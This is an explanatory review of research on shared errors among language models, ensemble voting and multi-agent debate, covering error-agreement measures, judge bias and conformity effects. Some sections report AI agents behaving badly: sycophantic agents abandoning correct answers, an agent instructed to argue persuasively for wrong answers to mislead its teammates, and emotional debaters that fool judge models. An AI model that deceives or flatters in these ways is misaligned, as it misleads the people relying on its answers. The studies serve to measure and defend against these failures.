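When only the chosen answers are available, CAPA is calculated as if each had probability 1. Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would then agree by chance on 52% of them, which is 0.49 for both being right plus 0.09/3 for both choosing the same wrong option. If they choose the same option on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.5. Probabilities matter when a model is nearly undecided. If one model splits two options 49% to 51% and another 51% to 49%, their top answers differ although the models barely disagree. The observed agreement used in CAPA is 50% on that question, while comparing only top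 answers would give 0%.

| Measure | Adjusts for accuracy | Separates different wrong answers | Uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of correctness | Yes | No | No |
| Error consistency | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement when both err | Yes | Yes | No |
| CAPA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How many independent votes a group is worth

The formula that Nguyen and colleagues applied to debate messages also works for teams of models. If the errors of $n$ estimates have correlation $r$, the estimates are equivalent to $m=n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones. When each estimate has error variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the correlated estimates has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$, and the average of $m$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting these variances equal gives the formula. At $r=0.5$, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones and fifteen to about 1.9.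 Adding more models never raises the total above $1/r$, which is 2 in this case.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes, because two groups with the same accuracy and correlation between models can differ greatly in how often their majority is right. Suppose each model is right on 70% of questions, each question has one possible wrong answer, and correctness has a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of models. In one group, the models all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest. In the other, each model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 63% of the questions and a 28% chance on each of the others. The table shows the accuracy of each group's majority vote, in percent.

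| Source of the correlation | One model | Five | Fifteen | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers on half the questions | 70 | 77 | 82 | 85 |
| Easier and harder questions | 70 | 68 | 64 | 63 |

More votes raise accuracy for the first group and lower it for the second. A correlation of 0.5 therefore suggests that extra models will add little information, but it isn't enough to predict how accurate a vote will be.

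Averaging is the natural way to combine numerical estimates, so it allows a cleaner test of the formula. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

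One study split each error into a part that all runs of a model share on a given problem and a part that varies between runs. The shared part accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance. Thirty runs of one model were therefore equivalent to only 1.1 independent runs, and teams of thirty reduced the average error by a median of 1.7%. Errors from runs of different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes thirty such runs equivalent to about 1.65 independent runs.

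On any single problem, the copies' estimates varied independently around the same wrong number, so averaging them only located that number more precisely. Over two exchanges, debate similarly reduced the spread of estimates in teams of five by 93% but left the error the agents shared almost unchanged. In a second set of runs, agents that revised their answers alone did about as well as those that read one another's.

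### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues estimated how much two models' agreement on shared errors depends on their features. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its first row is the estimate for two models of average accuracy from different developers, with different architectures where that information was available.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level of agreement | 39.8 | 60.2 |
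| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which lists open models, a shared developer and architecture together add about 14 points. On HELM, which includes many proprietary models, accuracy matters far more than the developer. Someone who picks the best model from each of several companies would therefore avoid the shared errors that come from a common developer, but not those that come with high accuracy.

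Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. On HELM, a Google model called text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel and colleagues also found with CAPA that errors grow more alike as models become more capable. This may be because developers increasingly train on the same text with the same methods. But the questions that strong models still get wrong may also be those with the most tempting wrong answers, and neither CAPA nor agreement on shared errors corrects for this. A faulty answer key would also make errors look more alike, because models that agree on the true answer would all be marked wrong.

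On the Fermi problems, by contrast, the correlation between two models' average errors was about the same within a family (0.833) as between families (0.825), and chance could easily produce the difference. Pairs of the same generation had a higher correlation than other pairs (0.871 compared with 0.824), but Fortuna and Bertalanič treat this test as exploratory, like all their tests except one set on changes to the prompts.

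These results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues. The Fermi study's 15 models make only 105 pairs, and nearly all the same-family pairs are Qwen models, so an effect of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The Hugging Face data have more than 60,000 pairs. The Fermi study also used a different measure, whether models miss a number in the same direction and by similar amounts. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which raises the correlation between any two of them. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, correlations between models stayed between 0.60 and 0.69. Faulty answers in the key were not the main cause of the shared errors either, since removing the 29 of 529 problems flagged by an audit reduced the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

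### When the judge makes the same mistake

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key and grading the other models against them. A wrong answer then counts as right whenever the judge makes the same mistake. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

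Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

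Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the human tendency to favour people like oneself. But the judge needn't have any such preference. If it has learned the same falsehood as the model it is judging, it will accept the answer for that reason alone, so hiding the models' names wouldn't help.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A recent test shows how these correlations affect a vote among current models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from 12 developers, without internet access, on 305 four-option questions. Legal experts had reviewed the questions, which mostly test knowledge of the law and rarely require long reasoning.

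| Method | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 0.843 |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 |
| At least one model right | 0.984 |

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Majority voting still beat the average model by almost ten points and did better than 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is too strong. Voting would be a reasonable choice for someone who did not know which model was best, but a user who had tested the models on a few hundred similar questions would have done better to use only Gemini.

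Shared errors only partly explain why the vote scored below Gemini. The vote also gave Command R, which scored 0.577, the same weight as Gemini. A vote limited to the four models that scored above 0.85 might have come closer to Gemini's score or exceeded it.

If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on $1-0.75^{15}\approx 98.7\%$ of the questions. The figure of 98.4% is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. Knowledge certainly produced many of the right answers, and all 15 models were right on 95 questions. On the hardest questions, though, a single right answer among the fifteen may well be a lucky guess, and no method of combining answers could be expected to find it.

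The 87% is also not directly comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM, because counting the models that chose the most popular wrong answer gives a higher figure than counting the pairs that agree. If three of four mistaken models choose one option and the fourth chooses another, 75% of them chose the most popular wrong answer, but only three of the six pairs agree, or 50%.

Some of the shared failures have obvious causes. Two of the hardest questions are about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depends on a 2024 court ruling that may be too recent for the models' training. Models also tended to choose specific answers over options such as "none of the above". Adding more models can't supply a missing document, and it would help with the tendency towards specific answers only if the new models didn't share it.

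Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they interpret as a sign that ability matters more than the developer. But they used raw agreement, which rises with accuracy. If the models' errors were unrelated, Opus and Gemini would still both be right on 79% of the questions, and Opus and Sonnet on only 70%. Testing whether the models make similar mistakes would require a measure that adjusts for accuracy, such as CAPA.

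### The limit on what more models can add

If models share errors, adding more of them eventually stops helping. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate where this happens for true-or-false questions. In their mathematical model, each question has a hidden value $U$ that affects every language model, with low values making the question harder. Language model $j$ also has its own random component $\xi_j$. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and they combine as

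$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_j.$$

The language model is wrong when $Z_j$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, chosen so that the model's accuracy is $\alpha$. The larger $\rho$ is, the more the outcome depends on the shared difficulty.

With an unlimited number of language models, the individual components cancel out. Most models are then wrong exactly when $\sqrt{\rho}\,U<\tau$, so even the best way of combining the answers has an error rate of

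$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate, this floor is 6.2% at $\rho=0.3$, 12.8% at $\rho=0.55$ and 17.3% at $\rho=0.8$. One model alone is wrong 20% of the time, so at the highest of these correlations an unlimited number of models removes less than three points of error.

The hidden correlation $\rho$ is higher than the correlation of correctness. For models that are right half the time, a $\rho$ of 0.55 corresponds to a correctness correlation of 0.37. The theorem assumes that all models are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, so in practice a careful choice of models can lower the floor.

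Turkmen and colleagues tested this on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that they converted to true-or-false form. The average $\rho$ across 12 models was 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 between OpenAI's models and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families, so the developer mattered a good deal here. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the right answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best choice would be the most accurate models.

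The method first chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than other OpenAI models. This group of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU, the best group of six had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models.

Those gains are small, and the gains over a single model are even smaller. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the medical questions in one of the runs, and GPT-4.1 alone was wrong on 15.0% of the MMLU questions. Using five or six models therefore removed less than one percentage point of error. Choosing models because they are different is a mistake when they differ mainly in being less accurate. A rival method that put more emphasis on avoiding similar answers did worse because it added GPT-4.1-nano, which is only 67% accurate on the medical questions.

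Selecting the models and combining their answers both relied on labelled questions. The program learned which label was most likely for each pattern of answers, and twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns. Many of these were rare or absent in the labelled data, so results got worse with all twelve models.

A labelled set can be more useful when there are fewer patterns to learn. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of events in prediction-market questions. A logistic regression learned one weight for each model from 160 older questions. On 94 newer questions, it was more accurate than every individual model and than simple averages of their estimates, as measured by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

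This is better evidence for mixing models than the equal vote on Colombian law. However, 94 forecasts are a small sample, and forecasting is a different task from recalling facts. Douven also found that models had an unfair advantage on events that happened before their training ended. Frontier models led small ones by 35.8% on the full set, but by 8.9% on questions settled after every model's training cutoff. A team chosen on old questions may therefore include models that scored well only because the answers were in their training data.

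### Diversity or a stronger member?

A mixed team can beat copies of one model because its members make different mistakes or because some of them are better. Suppose three copies each have the chances of being right used earlier, 95% on the easier questions and 28% on the harder ones. Each copy is right 70% of the time overall, and a majority vote of the three is right 69% of the time. If three different models replace them, each also 70% accurate but finding unrelated sets of questions hard, the vote is right 78% of the time. The entire gain comes from diversity, since each model is only as accurate as the copy it replaced.

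If a 90% accurate model with unrelated errors then replaces one of the three, the vote's accuracy rises to 87%. This second gain comes from adding a stronger model, but the vote is still less accurate than that model alone. The best weights for these three models would let the strongest outvote the other two combined, so the weaker models would never affect the result.

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) makes one of the best-known cases for mixing models. Its three agents were ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude 2. Each agent first gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence score. The program groups the explanations by answer and shows them to all three agents with the scores, and each agent then revises its answer. The agents repeat this for up to three rounds, stopping as soon as they all agree. After each round, a vote weighted by adjusted confidence scores decides the team's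 answer.

The agents also see examples of explanations that corrected the others' answers. For each agent, Chen and colleagues found four questions that it got wrong alone but right when given a human explanation. The other two agents receive these questions and explanations before they debate with it.

ReConcile beat debates among copies of ChatGPT by up to 11.4%, with the largest lead on questions about dates. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, it beat GPT-4 by 3.4% without using GPT-4 as one of its models. Most tests used 100 questions, so the lead over GPT-4 is only three or four questions, but Chen and colleagues report similar trends on the full sets for both tasks.

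Chen and colleagues also examined which parts of the method were necessary. The date questions come without human explanations, so the agents had no persuasive examples to read, but ReConcile still improved greatly on them. An ordinary majority vote also worked well, and the adjusted confidence scores added only a little. They conclude that using different models contributes the most.

That conclusion is plausible, but replacing two copies of ChatGPT with Bard and Claude 2 changes the team's strength as well as its variety. A result on MATH comes closer to separating the two effects. A version that included DeepSeekMath, a specialised mathematics model, beat both DeepSeekMath and GPT-4 by 8%. The strength of the individual models can't alone explain a lead over the strongest of them, but with only 100 questions, eight points is not much more than the likely error.

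*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that arranges different models in layers. Each model reads all the answers from the previous layer and then writes its own. A system of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. That leaderboard uses a language model to judge the quality of replies, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements.

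*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tests whether the gains come from mixing different models. It compares mixtures with Self-MoA, which combines several answers from a single strong model. Self-MoA did better on many benchmarks, particularly when the models in the mixture differed in quality. Sampling one strong model several times still provides some variety, without adding answers from weaker models. The paper also identifies some conditions under which mixing models can help.

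Fortuna and Bertalanič's comparison best separates the effect of mixing models from the effect of using stronger ones. They compared 4,928 mixtures of two to five models with same-model teams of each mixture's members. The median reduction in error, relative to the average of those teams, was 6.3%, about four times the gain from using five copies of a model instead of one. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error by the same measure, so different models do cancel some of one another's errors. But that mixture was not detectably better than a team of copies of its best member, and none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b.

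Among the mixtures of five models, a team's error closely followed its members' average accuracy (correlation 0.98) and had almost no relation to how alike their errors were (−0.10). The models varied widely in accuracy, so diversity probably had less effect than it would among models of similar accuracy. The teams' estimates were also simple averages, without learned weights.

Other evidence for mixed teams is mostly favourable but rarely separates the two effects. In the broad test of five debate methods described earlier, teams of different models beat teams of copies. Goel and colleagues found a related benefit in training. Across 12 pairs of models, a strong model gained more from a weaker one's labels when the two made different errors, which suggests that even a weaker model can have knowledge that a stronger one lacks. In a debate, however, the weaker model's arguments may instead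 lead the stronger one to abandon a right answer.

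## Persuasion, conformity and confident wrong agents

An agent in a debate usually cannot look anything up, so it has to judge the other agents' answers from the text in its prompt. A sound argument in that text can improve its answer. But the agent may also respond to how many others gave an answer, how certain they sounded, whether an answer was its own, and which one it read last. These cues can spread a wrong answer through the group as easily as a right one.

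### How a right vote turns wrong

Suppose three agents are asked when the Tarn Bridge opened. Agents A and B both give the correct year, 1931, but B adds that it isn't sure. Agent C answers 1927 and claims that the date is well documented.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 1931 | 1931 | 1927 | 1931 |
| After one exchange | 1931 | 1927 | 1927 | 1927 |
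| After two exchanges | 1927 | 1927 | 1927 | 1927 |

In the first exchange, B sees one answer for each year, treats C's certainty as evidence, and switches to C's answer. A is now outnumbered and switches too in the second exchange. No agent has produced a fact about the bridge, but the group now gives the wrong year unanimously, which looks more reliable than the two-to-one vote it started with.

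Wrong answers don't have to be more persuasive than right ones for this to lower a team's accuracy. Suppose only two answers are in play and the agents split two to one. The lone agent joins the majority 30% of the time, and each majority agent joins the lone one 10% of the time, whichever side is right. The majority keeps its lead if both its members stay (0.81), or if one leaves and the lone agent takes its place (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.054). It loses the lead in the other 13.6% of cases. If the vote was right on a share $a$ of such questions, and debate reverses a share $f$ of all majorities, the new share is

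$$a(1-f)+(1-a)f=a-f(2a-1).$$

With $a=0.7$ and $f=0.136$, accuracy falls from 70% to 64.6%, because there are more right majorities to overturn than wrong ones. To keep accuracy at 70%, agents would have to overturn wrong majorities at about 2.3 times the rate at which they overturn right ones (0.7/0.3).

### Ten teams of strong and weak models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested every possible team of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Alone, these models scored 74.8%, 57.0% and 41.6% on CommonsenseQA, so the teams ranged from three strong agents to three weak ones. The agents answered separately, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's responses. The table gives the percentage of questions each team's vote got right before and after the debate, over five runs of 100 questions.

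| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
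| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

All ten teams got worse on CommonsenseQA, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Most of these scores have a standard error of about two points or more, so the smaller drops are weak evidence individually. The teams were also built from the same three models, so their results aren't independent. The average change was −3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU, and +0.3 on GSM8K.

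One reason for the difference may be that an agent can check an arithmetic solution, while many CommonsenseQA questions have several defensible answers. In one question about what a product has a reputation for doing if it doesn't last, the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart", and a fluent agent could make a case for either.

Wynn and colleagues emphasise that accuracy can fall even when strong models outnumber weak ones. The table supports this only weakly for GPT-4o-mini, because no loss exceeds 2.2 points when two GPT agents debate one weaker agent. The evidence is clearer for the team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost 8.0, 8.2 and 6.8 points on the three tasks. Three Llama agents lost only about half as much on each.

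The gains in the table are not in themselves a reason to mix models. Debate raised the MMLU score of the team with one agent of each kind by 5.6 points, to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Giving two weaker models an equal vote had lowered the team's accuracy, and debate recovered only part of that loss.

The team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents scored 90.2% on GSM8K before debate, which can't come from majority voting alone. A correct majority needs at least one Mistral agent to be right. A single Mistral agent gets 34.2% of the problems right, so at least one of the two is right on at most 68.4% of them. The program must often have returned GPT-4o-mini's answer when no two agents agreed, or when it couldn't read the others' answers. For this team, the comparison is therefore partly between debate and GPT-4o-mini by itself.

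More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, as happened with Ministral on hard arithmetic in *The Cost of Consensus*. Agents that kept a right answer through the first exchange were more likely to give it up in the second. An agent with the right answer was most likely to switch when no other agent agreed with it, and less likely with each agent that did. Some of this switching is reasonable, since an answer that no other agent gives is more often wrong. But switching for that reason does harm when the agent's own reasoning was sound.

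However, other agents' messages may not explain the whole loss. Wynn and colleagues compare debate with the vote taken before it, rather than with agents that revised their answers alone. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review its own CommonsenseQA answers, accuracy roughly halved with no other agent involved. The result also depends on the models. In *Debate or Vote*, debate among Qwen agents was more accurate than their vote on CommonsenseQA.

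### Agents that are too agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, and it probably comes from training that rewards agreeable replies. Du and colleagues suspected that such training also made the models in their debates agree easily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task, and proposes several ways to measure it.

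Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one of them is right. It is the share of these questions on which the agents do not all end up with the right answer. On CommonsenseQA, the rate was 86.4% for two Llama-3.3-70B agents and 49.4% for three. The two agents' accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 85.0% for one agent alone.

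These rates are high, but they don't measure deference alone. If one agent keeps the right answer and its partner keeps a wrong one, the question counts as a collapse even though neither deferred. Both stubbornness and agreeableness therefore raise the rate. The lower rate for three agents doesn't necessarily mean they are less sycophantic, because three agents can start with a majority for the right answer, unlike a divided pair.

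Yao and colleagues have two measures that come closer. The first counts how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. For the second, GPT-5-mini compares an agent's revised answer with the messages the agent was responding to, and scores the answer from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). If GPT-5-mini scores accurately, the second measure can distinguish an agent that found its own mistake from one that gave in.

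They also wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. Teams of only highly agreeable debaters did worst, and the best teams combined troublemakers and peacemakers. When a judge decided the outcome, how agreeable the judge was made little difference. Assigning dissent is a plausible remedy, but eight prompts give 64 possible settings for just two debaters, and the best of so many will look better than it is unless it is tested on new questions. Smit and colleagues had already found that the right amount of disagreement changed with the task and the model.

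Wynn and colleagues tried giving agents a stronger incentive to answer correctly. Political scientists have found that people's answers to factual questions show less partisan bias when correct answers earn money, so the new prompt promised agents a payoff for every correct answer and told them to maximise it. It didn't significantly reduce corruptions, and in many cases they became more frequent. Perhaps the prompt encouraged agents to switch to the majority's answer, which can seem safer. It also couldn't help an agent that was already trying to answer correctly but misjudged which answer was right.

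Another remedy is to hide who said what. Debate prompts normally distinguish an agent's own previous answer from the others', and removing these labels forces the agent to treat both sources alike. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, model an agent that gives the two sources different weights, and propose a coefficient that measures how strongly it favours its peer over itself. Across several models and benchmarks, they found that deferring to a peer was far more common than sticking to one's own answer.

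Hiding the labels removes a bias, but it doesn't necessarily raise accuracy. Suppose one agent is right, the other is wrong, and each adopts its partner's answer 70% of the time. The two switches are equally likely, so on average one of the two agents is still right. If hiding the labels lowers both rates to 50%, the average stays the same. Any gain in accuracy would have to come from agents paying more attention to the arguments once the source no longer influences them. Even with names hidden, the number of agents behind each answer is still visible.

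### Majorities and stated confidence

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles to study the influence of majorities. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents must work out every role from what the characters say about one another. After making their own proposals, they discuss one character at a time and may revise the role they proposed for that character. The puzzles require no outside facts, so they test only reasoning.

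When an agent's answer was right and most of the team shared it, the agent was still right after the discussion more than 97% of the time. When most of the team shared an agent's wrong answer, the agent switched to the right one much less often: 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, and 3.6% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the teams. These corrections were rare, but they raised a team's final accuracy more than any other kind of change.

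Wu and colleagues attribute the low recovery rates to majority pressure. That is probably part of the explanation, but these agents already held the majority's wrong answer before the discussion. Several agents tend to make the same mistake on a hard character, so these agents might have struggled to correct it even alone. A cleaner test would keep an agent's first answer the same and vary how many others appear to agree with it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, agents in a minority also kept right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones, so they didn't simply follow the majority.

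Debate also raised accuracy a great deal in these puzzles. The share that the team solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. But the starting figures come from each agent's first proposal for the whole puzzle, and the agents then discussed it one character at a time. An agent working through the characters alone might also have improved, so the exchange of arguments may not account for the whole gain.

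Agents in these experiments rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the program normally hid the ratings from the other agents. Showing the ratings changed final accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7, which is not a detectable effect. Hiding the ratings may make little difference if agents can still write that they are certain of their conclusions.

A language model, DeepSeek-R1, also rated how sound each argument was. Agents that followed highly rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, while most of the agents that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. Attention to good reasoning may explain this difference, but a rater that can solve the puzzle may also rate arguments highly because they support the right answer, which would produce similar figures.

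### The answer an agent reads last

A debate program must list the other agents' responses in some order in the prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that responses near the end have more influence. In their main tests, ten agents answered a question and revised once. The experimenters used the answer key to move correct answers to the end of the list, without changing any answer's wording or how many agents gave it.

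The table gives the percent accuracy of some of the nine models on two reasoning tasks, ordering objects from clues and naming shapes from drawing instructions. In the last column, the program ranks answers by how many agents gave them and puts the most common one last, so it needs no answer key.

| Model and task | Vote | Ordinary debate | Right answers last | Most common answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
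| Qwen2.5-3B, ordering | 54.0 | 41.2 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordering | 60.2 | 70.4 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, shapes | 74.0 | 65.2 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shapes | 66.4 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen-Plus, ordering | 92.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.4 |

The order of answers wouldn't affect an agent that only counted them, so the fourth column is direct evidence that these models don't just count. Averaged over all nine models and three tasks, putting right answers last raised accuracy by 7.8 points over ordinary debate, and the practical version raised it by 2.3. The larger gain isn't achievable in practice because it requires already knowing which answers are right. The practical version gives the majority extra influence, so it also strengthens a majority that is wrong.

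The effect works for falsehoods too. For three questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 right and 40 wrong solutions and gave an agent growing lists of them. When the right solutions came first, about 20 wrong ones at the end were enough to change half the outcomes, even though the right ones outnumbered them two to one. When the wrong solutions came first, right ones at the end had a similar influence.

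Shuffling the speaking order for each debate is a simple precaution. Random and fixed orders were about equally accurate in repeated trials, but shuffling keeps the same agent from always speaking last, which matters most when that agent is unreliable or malicious.

### An agent told to be wrong

The agents discussed so far were all trying to answer correctly. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave one agent in a team of three a wrong answer to defend. The other two answered honestly, and all three then exchanged and updated their responses twice. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the accuracy of the team's vote from the first answers to the last. MedMCQA contains medical entrance exam questions, and the legal task concerns cases before the US Supreme Court.

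| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

These losses come only from persuasion, but the hostile agent also casts a wrong vote before it has persuaded anyone. If each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently, and each question has one possible wrong answer, three honest agents produce a right majority 89.6% of the time. If one of the three is hostile, both of the others have to be right, which happens 64% of the time. Amayuelas and colleagues report that the system's accuracy generally fell by between 10% and almost 40%.

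GPT-4o resisted best, and its agents agreed with the hostile agent less at the end of the debate than at the start. The hostile agent seems to have used the same model as its targets, so GPT-4o may have been hard to fool or poor at arguing for false answers. When another model picked the most persuasive of several candidate arguments, GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points on TruthfulQA became a loss of 5.0, and GPT-3.5's loss grew to 32.4. This suggests that GPT-4o resisted partly because the hostile agent's original arguments were weak.

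Longer debates didn't help on TruthfulQA, where agents that had adopted the wrong answer kept it even when the debate ran to nine rounds. Larger teams of up to six agents were more accurate overall, because one wrong vote counts for less in a larger group, but their accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion. Warning the honest agents that someone might try to mislead them helped most models but not all. These results are from 2024 and mostly cover small or old models, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is a good reason not to apply the figures to current systems.

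### Judges who hear both sides

In most of the experiments above, the agents that argue also decide the answer. A separate judge has no earlier answer to defend and no majority to join, but a confident argument can still mislead it. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested this on TruthfulQA with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One agent explained the right answer in neutral terms. Another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without expressing any doubt. A third run of the same model family read both explanations once, in random order, and chose between them.

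The basic measure is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each decision by the judge's confidence. If $w_i$ is 1 when the judge is wrong on question $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its confidence, the weighted rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

If a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9, and right on the other 80 with a confidence of 0.6, its basic rate is 20% and its weighted rate is 18/66, or 27%. The weighted rate is higher because the judge is more confident when it is wrong.

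All five models sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. One question asks which Spanish football club with a white and black kit, called "Real" something, helped found the national league. The answer is Real Unión, but the persuasive agent argued for Real Madrid. Errors were generally least common when explanations were limited to 90 to 120 words. Several models did worse with longer explanations, perhaps because the persuasive agent had more room for rhetoric.

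The experiment shows that these judges are unreliable, but not that persuasion is the cause. TruthfulQA's false answers are popular misconceptions, and a judge that has learned one might choose it without reading any argument. Separating the effect of rhetoric from any existing bias toward the misconception would require comparing this experiment with two other versions, one in which both agents write neutrally and one in which the judge sees only the two answers.

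Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained a much more encouraging result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers over three rounds, while the judge saw only the debate. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. In one comparison condition, the judge questioned a single advocate, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. In another, the judge simply guessed between the two answers.

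| Judge | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate. Debaters got better at defending both right and wrong answers, but they improved more when defending the right one. With a single advocate, the same technique made judges less accurate, since there was no opponent to expose misleading arguments.

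This doesn't contradict the failures described above, because the experiments differ in almost every respect that should matter.

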